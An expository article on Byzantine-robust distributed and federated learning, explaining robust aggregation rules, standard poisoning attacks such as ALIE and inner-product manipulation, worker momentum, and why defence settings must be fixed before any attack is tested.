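# Tuning Byzantine-robust learning to each attack, and whether its defences survive adaptive attackers

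## How training with untrusted workers is attacked and defended

Byzantine-robust learning studies how a group of computers can train one machine learning model together when some of them may send false information. The word "Byzantine" comes from distributed computing, where Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described in 1982 a group of Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan even though some of them are traitors. In machine learning, the unreliable participant might be a phone that someone has reprogrammed, a computer with a faulty network card, or a hospital whose records are mislabelled. Researchers design both rules for combining the participants' contributions and attacks that break those rules. Most defences contain at least one number that the defender must choose before training starts. This choice must not depend on the attack, because the attacker can change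 tactics afterwards.

### The training loop

A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, and a loss function measures how badly the model does on some data. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training takes small steps the other way. In distributed training one machine, the server, holds the current parameters $x_t$, and $n$ other machines, the workers, hold the data. A round goes like this:

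1. The server sends $x_t$ to every worker.
2. Worker $i$ draws a small random batch of its own data, computes the gradient $g_i$ on that batch and sends it back.
3. The server turns the $n$ vectors into one by means of an aggregation rule, $\mathrm{Agg}$.
4. The server takes a step of size $\gamma$, the learning rate: $x_{t+1} = x_t - \gamma\,\mathrm{Agg}(g_1,\dots,g_n)$.

Federated learning is the version in which the data never leave their owners. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), a software library for testing defences, gives hospitals, banks and edge devices as typical workers. Federated workers often take several training steps locally before reporting back, in which case they return a changed model instead of a gradient. The server must still combine the $n$ vectors it receives into one.

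Ordinary systems average what the workers send. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single bad worker can make this average, or any other weighted sum that gives every worker a nonzero weight, equal any vector. To make the average of $n$ workers' vectors equal $U$, the bad worker sends $nU$ minus the sum of what the others send. Suppose ten workers train a model with one parameter, nine of them honestly send 1, and the attacker wants the average to be −100. The attacker sends −1,009, which brings the sum to −1,000 and the average to −100. At a learning rate of 0.1, the parameter moves by 10 in the wrong direction. If all ten workers were honest, it would move by 0.1 in the right direction.

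### What the attacker may do

The server could reject an obviously wrong value like −1,009, but the attacker would then send something less extreme. Researchers therefore assume the worst case instead of trying to list plausible attacks. A Byzantine worker may send any vector, or nothing. It knows the data, the server's program and what the honest workers are sending in the current round, and it can coordinate with the other Byzantine workers. Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, assume the attacker also knows the random bits that the server draws, so averaging a random subset of workers gives no protection. Few real attackers know this much, but a defence that holds against such an attacker also holds against a weaker one. The server is honest in this model.

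The attacker faces two limits. The first is that the number of Byzantine workers, $f$, stays below $n/2$. If half the workers send one vector and half send another, the server cannot tell from the vectors which half is honest. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) still assumes this condition, written as $\delta < 1/2$ for the fraction $\delta = f/n$, and like most papers it also assumes that the defender knows an upper bound on $\delta$.

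The second limit is that the same workers stay Byzantine throughout. Early papers didn't require this, and Chen and colleagues let the attacker pick a new set of machines every round. Later work does require it. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021) showed that if Byzantine workers can swap identities freely, a worker's past behaviour carries no information about that worker, and no method can be sure of reaching the best model. They suggest registering participants in advance, which at least stops an attacker from posing as someone else.

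### Four rules in place of the average

Four aggregation rules recur in almost every experiment in the field, and a small example shows how they differ. Seven workers, two of them Byzantine, each send a value for a single parameter. The honest workers send 1, 5, 7, 8 and 9, whose mean is 6. Both Byzantine workers send −50, which brings the plain average of all seven values to −10.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that handle each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for every parameter $k$:

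$$\mathrm{Med}(g_1,\dots,g_n)_k = \mathrm{median}(g_{1,k},\dots,g_{n,k}).$$

In order, the seven values run −50, −50, 1, 5, 7, 8, 9, and the fourth is 5. The trimmed mean drops the $b$ smallest and the $b$ largest values and averages the rest. With $g_{(i),k}$ for the $i$-th smallest value of parameter $k$,

$$\mathrm{TM}(g_1,\dots,g_n)_k = \frac{1}{n-2b}\sum_{i=b+1}^{n-b} g_{(i),k}.$$

With $b=2$, the values 1, 5 and 7 remain and their mean is 4.33. But the defender may set $b$ too low. With $b=1$, one of the two −50s stays in and the result is −5.8.

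The geometric median, which Chen and colleagues used (on averages of small groups of workers), looks at whole vectors. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them:

$$\mathrm{GM}(g_1,\dots,g_n) = \arg\min_{v}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert v-g_i\rVert.$$

Minimizing the sum of squared distances would give the ordinary average, so the geometric median's robustness comes entirely from not squaring. For a single parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median, 5 in the example. With more parameters, it can differ from the coordinate-wise median. For the three points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0), while the geometric median lies inside the triangle, at about (0.21, 0.21). The geometric median has no closed formula, so software approximates it in a few repeated steps. Many papers call the rule RFA, for robust federated averaging.

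Krum is the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed. It picks one worker's vector and discards the rest. Each vector gets a score, the sum of squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, and the lowest score wins:

$$\mathrm{Krum}(g_1,\dots,g_n) = \arg\min_{g_i}\sum_{j\in N_i}\lVert g_i-g_j\rVert^2,$$

where $N_i$ is the set of those neighbours. The proof needs $2f+2<n$, slightly more than an honest majority. In the example every vector has three neighbours that count. The value 7 scores 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, the value 8 scores 11, and each −50 scores 5,626, because after its twin its nearest neighbours are 1 and 5. Krum returns 7. Restricting the sum to near neighbours is essential. If the score ran over all workers, one attacker could send a huge vector to drag the centre of the whole group far away, and a second attacker could sit exactly at that centre and win.

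| Rule | Output (honest mean: 6) | What the defender must set |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −10 | nothing |
| Coordinate-wise median | 5 | nothing |
| Trimmed mean | 4.33 | $b$, the number to drop at each end |
| Geometric median | 5 | the number of approximation steps |
| Krum | 7 | $f$, the assumed number of attackers |

If the attackers replace −50 with −5,000,000, the four robust outputs don't change, and in that sense these rules work. But none of them returns 6, and the better attacks exploit the remaining error.

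### Why honest workers disagree

If all honest workers sent the same vector, the server could easily defend itself by taking whatever the majority sent. But honest workers' vectors differ, for two reasons.

One is sampling noise. A worker computes its gradient on a small batch, perhaps 32 images out of thousands, so the result is the true gradient plus a random error with mean zero and some variance $\sigma^2$. This randomness is why the method is called stochastic gradient descent. A batch of 32 has an error about 5.7 times smaller (the square root of 32) than a single example, but takes 32 times as much computation.

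The other reason is heterogeneity: workers hold different kinds of data, which larger batches do not change. A worker whose images are all sevens will send a gradient for sevens however many of them it uses. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, give an extreme case in which about half the workers hold +1 and the others −1. The true mean is close to 0, yet the median, the geometric median and Krum all return +1 or −1. They also trained models on an unbalanced version of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, split among 20 workers so that each held different digits, with no attacker present. Plain averaging reached 98.75% accuracy, while Krum reached about 90%, the geometric median 83% and the coordinate-wise median 80%. When every worker held the same mix of digits, all four methods scored above 97%.

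Both kinds of disagreement make attackers harder to detect. In the seven-worker example, the honest value 1 lies five units from the honest mean, so a rule that filters out distant values would remove it before removing a 4 sent by an attacker. The extreme case is the bucketing paper's mimic attack, in which all the attackers copy one honest worker. Each copy is a valid update, and no filter can tell the attackers from the worker they copy, but that worker's data now count several times over. With 5 attackers among 25 workers and different data on each worker, accuracy under Krum fell to 37%, while averaging without any defence still reached 93%. Malinovsky and colleagues note that without some bound on heterogeneity, a malicious update is indistinguishable from an honest one computed on other data.

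### Four standard attacks

**Sign-flipping** is the simplest attack. A Byzantine worker computes its gradient and sends the negative, $u = -g$. Many papers confusingly call this bit-flipping. Flipping the single bit that stores a number's sign does turn $g$ into $-g$, and *Fault Tolerant ML* (2024) describes the attack as being in the spirit of bits that arrive wrongly at the server. But the attack reverses the sign of every entry and leaves every size unchanged, whereas a memory fault would hit some bit of some number and could as easily multiply one entry by a vast factor. In a small example from the ByzFL library, three honest workers send 1, 4 and 7 for one parameter, and a fourth worker sends −4, the negative of their mean. The trimmed mean with $b=1$ is then 2.5 instead of 4, so the step has the right direction but is too short.

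In **label-flipping**, the worker computes its gradient as the protocol requires, but on data with wrong labels. With ten classes numbered 0 to 9, the usual version replaces each label $\ell$ by $9-\ell$, so a picture of a 2 is labelled 7. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) shifts every label by a constant instead. Label-flipping is a fairly weak attack, so withstanding it alone is little evidence that a defence is robust. Allen-Zhu, Ebrahimian and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, even argue that it can act as a regulariser, a mild disturbance that improves accuracy on new data.

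The other two attacks are the serious ones, and both use the disagreement among honest workers. **Inner-product manipulation** (IPM) comes from Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*. Earlier proofs had guaranteed that the server's output stays within some distance of the true gradient. Xie and colleagues pointed out that distance is the wrong thing to guarantee. A step lowers the loss only if it points broadly the right way, that is, if the inner product of the output with the true gradient is positive, and near the end of training the true gradient is so short that an output can be close to it and still point backwards. All the attackers send

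$$u = -\varepsilon\cdot\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \mathrm{honest}} g_i,$$

the honest mean, reversed and scaled by $\varepsilon$.

The best $\varepsilon$ depends on the rule, and large values work against the median. In the paper's example, three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which have a mean of 0.1. Two attackers send −4 and −2, making the median −0.1, which has the wrong sign. With 25 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, the theorem implies that extreme values can reverse the median on average once every coordinate of the true gradient is smaller than about 0.29 standard deviations of the noise. Training that converges eventually reaches this point, because the gradient shrinks and the noise doesn't.

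Krum also fails at small values of $\varepsilon$, but for a different reason. With $n=25$ and $f=11$, Krum adds up each vector's distances to its 12 nearest neighbours and selects the vector with the lowest total. The 11 attackers send identical vectors, so each has 10 neighbours at distance zero and only two nonzero distances in its total, while an honest vector has 12. Krum therefore selects the attackers' vector if it isn't too far from the honest ones. The plain average suffers less. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ it still points in the right direction, at 52% of the proper length, so at that strength IPM is specifically an attack on robust rules.

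**A little is enough** (ALIE) takes its name from the paper that introduced it, by Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*. For each parameter the attackers work out the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the honest values, and all of them send

$$u = \mu - z\,\sigma.$$

(The original adds $z\sigma$ where later papers subtract it. By symmetry the limit on $z$ is the same.) The question is how large $z$ can be before the shift stands out. Baruch and colleagues reasoned that the attackers want to hold the median, for which they need a majority. They have $f$ workers of their own, so they need $s=\lfloor n/2+1\rfloor-f$ honest workers who happen to lie even further out than they do. If honest values follow a bell curve, the largest $z$ that still leaves about $s$ honest workers outside is

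$$z = \max\left\{z : \phi(z) < \frac{n-f-s}{n-f}\right\},$$

where $\phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

*Learning from History* uses $n=25$ and $f=11$. Then $n/2+1$ is 13.5, which rounds down to 13, and $s=13-11=2$. Sorted by value, two honest workers come first, then the 11 attackers in places 3 to 13, then the other 12 honest workers, so the median, in 13th place, is an attacker's value. The fraction is 12 of the 14 honest workers, or 0.857. A table of the bell curve gives 0.8554 at 1.06 and 0.8577 at 1.07, so $z\approx1.06$. The first version of the ALIE paper divides by $n$ instead of $n-f$, which would give about 1.40 here. The factor depends strongly on the number of attackers. With 5 attackers among 25 workers, $s$ is 8 and $z$ is only 0.25.

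For the seven workers above, the attackers' shift is also 0.25 standard deviations. The honest values have mean 6 and standard deviation 2.83, so both attackers send 5.29, which becomes the median. Krum rejected −50 earlier, but it selects 5.29 because that value scores 3.0, while the lowest score among the honest values is 4.2. A shift of 0.7 does little damage in one round, but the attackers push in the same direction every time, while honest noise cancels over many rounds. Baruch and colleagues report that with 20% of the workers corrupt, the attack cut a model's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, by 50%. When all workers draw from the same pool of data, the attackers can estimate $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from their own data without seeing anyone else's.

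In their original form, IPM and ALIE use a fixed formula to set what the attackers send. An attacker who knows the server's aggregation rule can search for the vector that does the most damage against that rule.

### Worker momentum

All four rules use only the current round's gradients, and *Learning from History* proves that this alone is enough to make them fail. The proof compares two training problems. In the first, every worker is honest, but one occasionally draws a large gradient that carries real information. In the second, attackers forge such gradients about as often. The two problems have different solutions, but they can't be distinguished from one round's gradients without knowing who sent them. Any rule without memory therefore gets at least one of them wrong, by an amount proportional to $\delta\sigma^2$, however many rounds it runs. Memory makes it possible to distinguish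 them because the forgeries keep coming from the same workers.

The cheapest form of memory is worker momentum. Each honest worker sends a running average of its own gradients in place of the latest one:

$$m_{i,t} = (1-\beta)\,g_{i,t} + \beta\,m_{i,t-1}.$$

The server aggregates the $m_{i,t}$ as it would gradients. With $\beta=0.9$, each average covers roughly the last ten rounds. Independent errors from different rounds partly cancel, so the variance of what honest workers send falls to a tenth or less, and the standard deviation to less than a third. An attacker who still shifts by 1.06 of the old standard deviations is now more than three new standard deviations from the mean. Recomputing ALIE from the honest momentum vectors keeps the attacker hidden, but the shift shrinks along with the spread. The averaging has to happen at the workers. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura,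 Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier evidence that momentum at the server protects less well. This makes sense because the aggregation rule is then applied to the noisy vectors before they are averaged over time.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments of *Learning from History*, momentum generally improved every aggregation rule, most of all against ALIE and IPM. However, momentum relies on old gradients computed on earlier versions of the model, and the defender must also choose $\beta$. It also doesn't remove heterogeneity, the differences between workers' data. If a worker holds only images of sevens, averaging its gradients over time makes them steadier, but they still reflect only sevens. Malinovsky and colleagues give every worker a momentum buffer, but their guarantee still contains an error term for heterogeneity that remains however many rounds are run.

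## Why one setting must hold against every attack

The trimmed mean needs a value for $b$, Krum needs $f$, and worker momentum needs $\beta$. The best value often depends on what the attackers send. A researcher who simulates both sides can try several values under each attack and report the best result for each. A real defender has to settle on one value before the attacker chooses an attack.

### The order of choice

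Byzantine workers can send anything, not only published attacks such as sign-flipping and ALIE. An attacker can wait until the defender has chosen the settings, look for an attack that works against them, and switch to another one partway through training. So an experiment in which a setting stops sign-flipping does not guarantee that the setting will stop a different attack from the same workers.

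In an appendix to *Learning from History*, Karimireddy and colleagues compare their method with SafeguardSGD, a defence whose inventors used different thresholds for different attacks. They object that "the attacker is allowed to adaptively change attacks after tuning", so a Byzantine-robust algorithm must work without additional tuning.

Attackers often know some of the settings, because in federated learning the server sends the learning rate, batch size and number of local training passes to all workers, including malicious ones. Lachnit and Karame (2025) assume this in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, a study of backdoor attacks, which teach a model to misclassify only inputs that carry a chosen trigger. In their threat model, honest workers must fix their training settings in advance, and attackers adapt theirs in response, without knowing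 the server's aggregation rule or the honest workers' updates. Keeping a threshold secret would not fully protect it, because every worker receives the new model each round and can see roughly what effect the last attack had.

### What attack-specific tuning measures

Let $R(s,a)$ be the error of the final model when the defender uses setting $s$ and the attacker uses attack $a$. Attack-specific tuning picks the best setting for each attack, so the worst result it can report is

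$$\max_a\,\min_s R(s,a).$$

A defender who commits to a setting and then meets the worst attack against it can get no better than

$$\min_s\,\max_a R(s,a).$$

This second quantity is never smaller. For any particular $s$ and $a$,

$$\min_{s'} R(s',a)\;\le\;R(s,a)\;\le\;\max_{a'} R(s,a').$$

Because the left end doesn't depend on $s$ and the right end doesn't depend on $a$, the inequality between them still holds when we take the worst attack on the left and the best setting on the right.

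The gap can be large. The following table illustrates it with invented errors. The setting is a clipping threshold, the length to which the server shortens any longer vector.

| Threshold | Sign-flipping | Label-flipping | ALIE | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| 10 | 15% | 25% | 20% | 25% |
| 100 | 60% | 10% | 12% | 60% |
| Best threshold for each attack | 8% | 10% | 12% | 12% |

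A paper that tuned the threshold separately for each attack would report errors of 8%, 10% and 12%, but no single threshold achieves all three. A defender's best single choice is 10, which limits the error to 25%. Attack-specific tuning would never select 10, because it isn't the best threshold against any of the three attacks. A defender who uses 100, the best threshold against two of them, gets an error of 60% if the attackers flip signs.

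The defender could also draw the threshold at random. With these numbers, setting it to 100 one time in six and to 10 otherwise lowers the expected error under the worst attack to 22.5%. But this only helps if the attacker can't see the draw, and Chen, Su and Xu assume an attacker who knows the server's random bits.

If one threshold had the lowest error in every column, the two quantities would be equal and separate tuning would do no harm. Attack-specific tuning therefore doesn't prove that a defence is weak, but it leaves out the number a defender needs, which is the worst error across all the attacks at a single threshold.

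### Definitions that cover every input

The formal definitions of robustness have the right order built in. In *Learning from History*, the server receives $n$ vectors, and at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of them come from honest workers. The honest vectors are independent, and the expected squared distance between any two of them is at most $\rho^2$. A rule is a $(\delta_{\max},c)$-robust aggregator if, for every $\delta\le\delta_{\max}$, its output $\hat x$ stays close to the honest mean $\bar x$:

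$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat x-\bar x\rVert^2\le c\,\delta\rho^2.$$

The definition places no condition on the other vectors, so the same $c$ must work whatever the attackers send. With no attackers, $\delta=0$ and the rule must return the honest mean exactly.

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, state the requirement more explicitly. An aggregation rule $F$ is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for any vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and any set $S$ of $n-f$ workers,

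$$\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x_S\rVert^2\le\frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i-\bar x_S\rVert^2,$$

where $\bar x_S$ is the mean over $S$. In words, the squared error is at most $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest vectors. "Any vectors" covers every attack. "Any set" is there because the server doesn't know which workers are honest, so the inequality must hold for every group that might be.

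A small case shows how demanding this is. Of seven workers, two of them Byzantine, five send 0 and two send 1. If the five zeros are the honest values, their variance is zero, so $F$ must return exactly 0. But the honest values might instead be the two ones and three of the zeros. Their mean is 0.4 and their variance 0.24, so an output of 0 has a squared error of 0.16, and $\kappa$ must be at least 0.16/0.24, or 2/3. The same calculation for general $n$ and $f$ gives $\kappa\ge f/(n-2f)$, which Allouah and colleagues prove as a lower bound for every aggregation rule.

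They then turn robustness in one round into a guarantee for the whole of training. Suppose that workers send gradients computed on all their data, and that the honest gradients have a variance of at most $G^2$, which measures heterogeneity. After $T$ rounds at a learning rate of $1/L$, the returned model $\hat x$ satisfies

$$\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}(\hat x)\rVert^2\le4\kappa G^2+\frac{4L\Delta}{T}.$$

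Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the honest workers' average loss, $L$ limits how quickly its gradient can change, and $\Delta$ is the starting loss minus the lowest possible loss. The bound has no term for the attack. If a rule satisfied the inequality for $\kappa$ only under sign-flipping, the bound on training would also hold only under sign-flipping.

The $(\delta_{\max},c)$ definition still lets the defender use $\rho$ to choose a setting. Karimireddy and colleagues drop this allowance in the bucketing paper. Their "agnostic" aggregator needs only $\delta$, not $\rho^2$, and must adapt to any value of $\rho^2$, which here includes differences between the workers' data as well as sampling noise. Their reason is that $\rho^2$ keeps changing during training, while $\delta$ stays constant. Krum, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median all qualify as agnostic if the server first averages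 the updates in small random groups, a step called bucketing. The group size depends only on $\delta$ and $\delta_{\max}$.

Their favoured rule, centered clipping, limits each worker's deviation from a reference point to a radius $\tau$. It is not agnostic, because the right radius depends on $\rho$. In their experiments they used $\tau=10/(1-\beta)$ for every attack, which gives 100 for $\beta=0.9$. They left adapting the radius automatically as an open problem.

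### Attack, task and number of attackers

The best value of a setting can depend on the attack, on the task, or on the number of attackers. Only dependence on the attack is forbidden. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning*, found all three when they trained on MNIST with 15 workers and clipped gradients at a fixed length before aggregation. A threshold of 2 worked well against sign-flipping, but training collapsed under label-flipping. With three attackers, 2 was the best of four thresholds when the workers' data differed strongly, while 20 did much better when they differed to an extreme degree. With four attackers and strongly differing data, accuracy at a threshold of 2 fell below 50%. (They also prove that no fixed clipping threshold preserves $(f,\kappa)$-robustness.)

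A defender can't use a setting that depends on the attack, because the attacker controls the attack. Constants in a convergence proof can also depend on it. The main theorem of *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) contains three constants that are hard to estimate because they depend on the unknown true gradient, the data, and the type and strength of the attack. Its supplement describes closed-form bounds for robust aggregation rules and a simulation method for any rule. An estimate from simulation applies only to the attacks simulated.

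**The task** includes the model, the noise in the gradients and the heterogeneity of the data. The attacker doesn't control these, so the defender may tune for them, although this can be difficult when the data are private. Good results on one task may not carry over to another. *DROP* (2025) compares defences against backdoors in ten training configurations with different settings, such as learning rate and batch size, and no existing defence protected the model consistently in all ten.

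Tuning for the task can nevertheless make a model more robust whatever the attacker does. Lachnit and Karame trained a model on CIFAR-10 with 100 workers, 10% of them malicious. For each learning rate of the honest workers, they varied the attackers' learning rate and recorded the backdoor's highest success rate. They were right to find this maximum before comparing the honest learning rates. Raising the honest learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 lowered the maximum by 52, 41 and 32 percentage points for three of the attacks, but by only 4 points for a fourth, A3FL. At 0.2 the backdoors were already much weaker, and accuracy on ordinary inputs was about the same as at 0.05.

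Lachnit and Karame also found the opposite mistake, in which researchers test an attack with defender settings that favour it. In the original A3FL experiments, the honest workers' learning rate dropped sharply just as the attack began. When Lachnit and Karame kept it constant at 0.02, the backdoor's success after the attack fell by about 42%, though ordinary accuracy also fell by up to 9.7%.

**The assumed number of attackers** is part of the threat model. Both definitions of robustness let the rule use $f$ or $\delta$. An attacker can raise the true number only by taking over more machines, not by changing tactics. If it exceeds the assumed number, the guarantee no longer applies, but the defender stated that condition in advance.

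### Objections

Real attackers may be much weaker than the theory assumes. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, found that several attacks that look consistently strong in idealised tests lose their effect under practical conditions, or visibly damage the model's ordinary performance. One reason is that large federated systems pick a few workers at random each round. They calculated that if the server picks 10 workers out of 100, an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least 4 of the 10. Of the 14 federated learning platforms they surveyed, 11 list no security guarantee. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, tested an attack on a language dataset with about 342,000 users, 50 of whom took part in each round. The attack had no effect, even on the plain average, as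 long as the attacker controlled fewer than 2% of the users.

These are good reasons to assume a small $f$, and perhaps to do without a defence in some very large systems, though they apply less to a group of banks or hospitals, where every member usually takes part in every round. They do not justify tuning for a named attack, because an attacker with two workers out of a hundred can switch from flipping signs to flipping labels by changing a few lines of code.

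In the formula, the objection removes attacks from the set over which the maximum is taken. The defender may remove an attack if something prevents it. For example, secure hardware might force every worker to compute its gradient correctly, so that attackers could only corrupt their data. This would help, because *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) concludes that Byzantine failures hurt performance on new data more than data poisoning does. But the defender would still need a single setting that holds against every way of corrupting the data.

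The defender could instead retune during training, and there is a good case for this because the spread of the honest updates changes as the model improves. However, the server would have to retune using what the workers send, and some of them are attackers. They can behave well while the server takes its measurements, or send vectors that push the threshold the wrong way. The retuning procedure also has settings, such as how many past rounds it considers, which the defender must choose before the attacker moves. The whole procedure must therefore hold against every attack, and some procedures do.

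The requirement doesn't forbid parameters, since every training method needs some. The theorem in *Fixing by Mixing* needs a learning rate of $1/L$, but $L$ is a property of the task. The default settings in *Learning from History* don't depend on the attack either: three approximation steps for the geometric median, a trimming level equal to the fraction of attackers, and a radius of 100 for centered clipping. How precisely the defender must set the parameters matters more than whether a method has any. If a threshold works only within a narrow range, a small misjudgement of the task can do as much damage as a wrong guess about the attack.

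Clean validation data, finally, can help to choose the settings that depend on the task. A server that has such data can train without attackers and pick a good learning rate. Lachnit and Karame assume this kind of testing before deployment, by a defender who knows nothing about the attackers' identities or strategies. But clean data contain no attacks. To choose a clipping threshold for its robustness, the defender has to simulate attacks, and the choice then depends on which ones. Many servers have no clean data at all, which is why Khan and colleagues prefer defences that don't need any. For their own experiments on image datasets, they pooled validation data from all workers to tune the training settings. That is easy in a simulation, but in a real federation the data stay with their owners, and some of the owners may be attackers. (Some defences use trusted data in another way, to judge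 the updates during training.)

### Fix the settings, then attack

A sound test follows the order of events in a real attack. The researcher first states $n$, $f$ and what the attackers know. The researcher can then choose the settings from theory, from runs without attackers, or from runs against a few practice attacks, provided that each setting has the same value for all the practice attacks. After that, the settings stay fixed.

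The attacks start only after that. They should include some that were not used in the tuning, and several strengths of each, such as different values of $\varepsilon$ for IPM and $z$ for ALIE. The attackers should also switch methods partway through some runs. Khan and colleagues recommend using both strong attacks from the literature and attacks tailored to the defence under test. The main result is the worst-case accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy over all these attacks. Running many attacks takes computing time but little extra programming, because ByzFL, the library by González and colleagues, lets a researcher describe all the experiments in a single configuration file.

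Many published tests don't meet this standard. Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on defences and found that about 40% used simple attacks such as sign-flipping, label-flipping or random noise. About half gave all workers the same kind of data, and about 30% used only MNIST, where almost any defence looks good. When 20% of the workers attacked a trimmed mean, accuracy on MNIST fell by less than one percentage point with a fast training algorithm, while the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 reached 50%.

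The choice of attacks matters as much as the choice of data. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, Khan and colleagues gave the workers very different data and again used a trimmed mean. Accuracy was 86% without an attack. An attack that pushes against the honest average, using only the signs of its entries, reduced accuracy to 59%. A stronger attack, which searches in every round for the largest shift that gets past the aggregation rule, reduced it to 51%. Testing without the stronger attack would have overstated the worst-case accuracy by eight points.

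Researchers must also decide when in training to measure accuracy. In *Adaptive Gradient Clipping*, Allouah and colleagues ran five attacks, recorded the highest accuracy the model reached under each, and reported the lowest of the five. By this measure, a model that climbs to 90% and then collapses counts as 90%, although a defender without clean test data wouldn't know when to stop. Accuracy in the last round is a stricter measure, but it can depend on when the run ends, and Chen and colleagues argue for reporting stability over time as well. Whichever measure researchers use, the lowest accuracy over five attacks is only an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy, because a sixth attack may do more damage.

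## SafeguardSGD and its thresholds

Karimireddy and colleagues claim that SafeguardSGD needs new thresholds for each attack. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, Faeze Ebrahimian, Jerry Li and Dan Alistarh presented this defence at a conference in 2021, in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*. The server keeps a record of what each worker has sent and expels any worker whose record strays too far from the others, as judged by two thresholds. Karimireddy and colleagues are right about the first version of the paper, but the published version sets the thresholds by a single rule. In the published experiments, however, the learning rate varies with the attack.

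### How the server expels a worker

The server starts by trusting all $n$ workers. A round $t$ then goes like this:

1. Each trusted worker $i$ sends a gradient $g_{i,t}$.
2. The server divides the gradient by the number of trusted workers and adds it to two running sums for that worker. The short sum $B_i$ restarts from zero every $T_0$ rounds, and the long sum $A_i$ every $T_1$ rounds.
3. The server looks for a median worker, which is any worker whose short sum lies within a distance $\theta_0$ of the short sums of more than $n/2$ workers. It does the same for the long sums with a threshold $\theta_1$.
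4. It expels every worker whose short sum is more than $2\theta_0$ from the median worker's short sum, or whose long sum is more than $2\theta_1$ from the median worker's long sum.
5. It averages the gradients from step 1 and takes an ordinary training step. A worker expelled in step 4 still counts in this average and drops out from the next round on.

The factor of two ensures that the server never expels an honest worker, provided $\theta$ is large enough for any two honest sums to lie within $\theta$ of each other. Every honest worker then qualifies as the median worker, because honest workers are the majority. A Byzantine worker can qualify too, but its sum must lie within $\theta$ of more than $n/2$ sums, at least one of which belongs to an honest worker. All other honest sums are within $\theta$ of that one, so they are within $2\theta$ of the median.

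### Why a steady attack stands out

An honest worker's gradient is the true gradient plus a random error, and errors from different rounds partly cancel. If a single error has typical length $\sigma$, the sum of $t$ errors has typical length $\sigma\sqrt t$, because the variances add and the typical length is the square root of their total. An attacker who adds the same shift $v$ in every round gets no cancellation, so the attacker's sum is off by $t\lVert v\rVert$. With a shift of length $0.3\sigma$, the attacker's sum is off by $1.2\sigma$ after four rounds, which is less than the $2\sigma$ typical of an honest worker. After 100 rounds, the attacker's sum is off by $30\sigma$, while an honest worker's is typically off by $10\sigma$.

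This is the weakness of ALIE, whose shift is too small to notice in any single round. Allen-Zhu and colleagues ran it with ten workers, four of them Byzantine, and a shift of 0.3 standard deviations. After 100 rounds the honest workers' sums were between 5.3 and 6.3 apart, and each attacker's sum was at least 12.5 from every honest one. The square-root argument predicts almost exactly this. A distance of 5.8 between two honest workers means that each has drifted by about $5.8/\sqrt2=4.1$, so $\sigma$ is 0.41. A hundred shifts of $0.3\times0.41$ add up to 12.3, and combining this with the honest worker's own drift gives $\sqrt{12.3^2+4.1^2}\approx13$. The server expelled all four attackers within 150 rounds. (The ALIE formula allows a shift of 0.43 for these numbers of workers, but a larger shift would only have exposed the attackers sooner.)

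An attacker can respond by shifting less. Halving the shift roughly quadruples the time to detection, so a small enough shift goes undetected for a whole window. But the total drift over a window of $T$ rounds must stay below a limit proportional to $\sqrt T$, so the average shift can be at most proportional to $1/\sqrt T$. Attackers can keep training from ever reaching a desired accuracy when a rule has no memory, but the proof shows that attackers who stay under SafeguardSGD's limits can only slow it down. The number of rounds needed is proportional to $\delta^2+1/n$, compared with $1/n$ without attackers. With four attackers among ten workers ($\delta=0.4$, $n=10$), these values are 0.26 and 0.10, so training takes 2.6 times as many rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

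### The thresholds that the theory prescribes

Suppose the defender wants the gradient's length to fall below $r$ for a model with $d$ parameters. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the main theorem prescribes

$$\gamma\sim\frac{r^2}{d\,(\delta^2+1/n)},\qquad T_0\sim\frac1\gamma,\qquad T_1\sim\frac{1}{\gamma\sqrt r},\qquad \theta_0\sim\sqrt{T_0},\qquad \theta_1\sim\sqrt{T_1}.$$

The short window is enough to prove that the loss keeps falling while the gradient is large. The proof uses the long window to show that training also escapes saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss could still fall in some direction. Escaping takes longer by a factor of $1/\sqrt r$.

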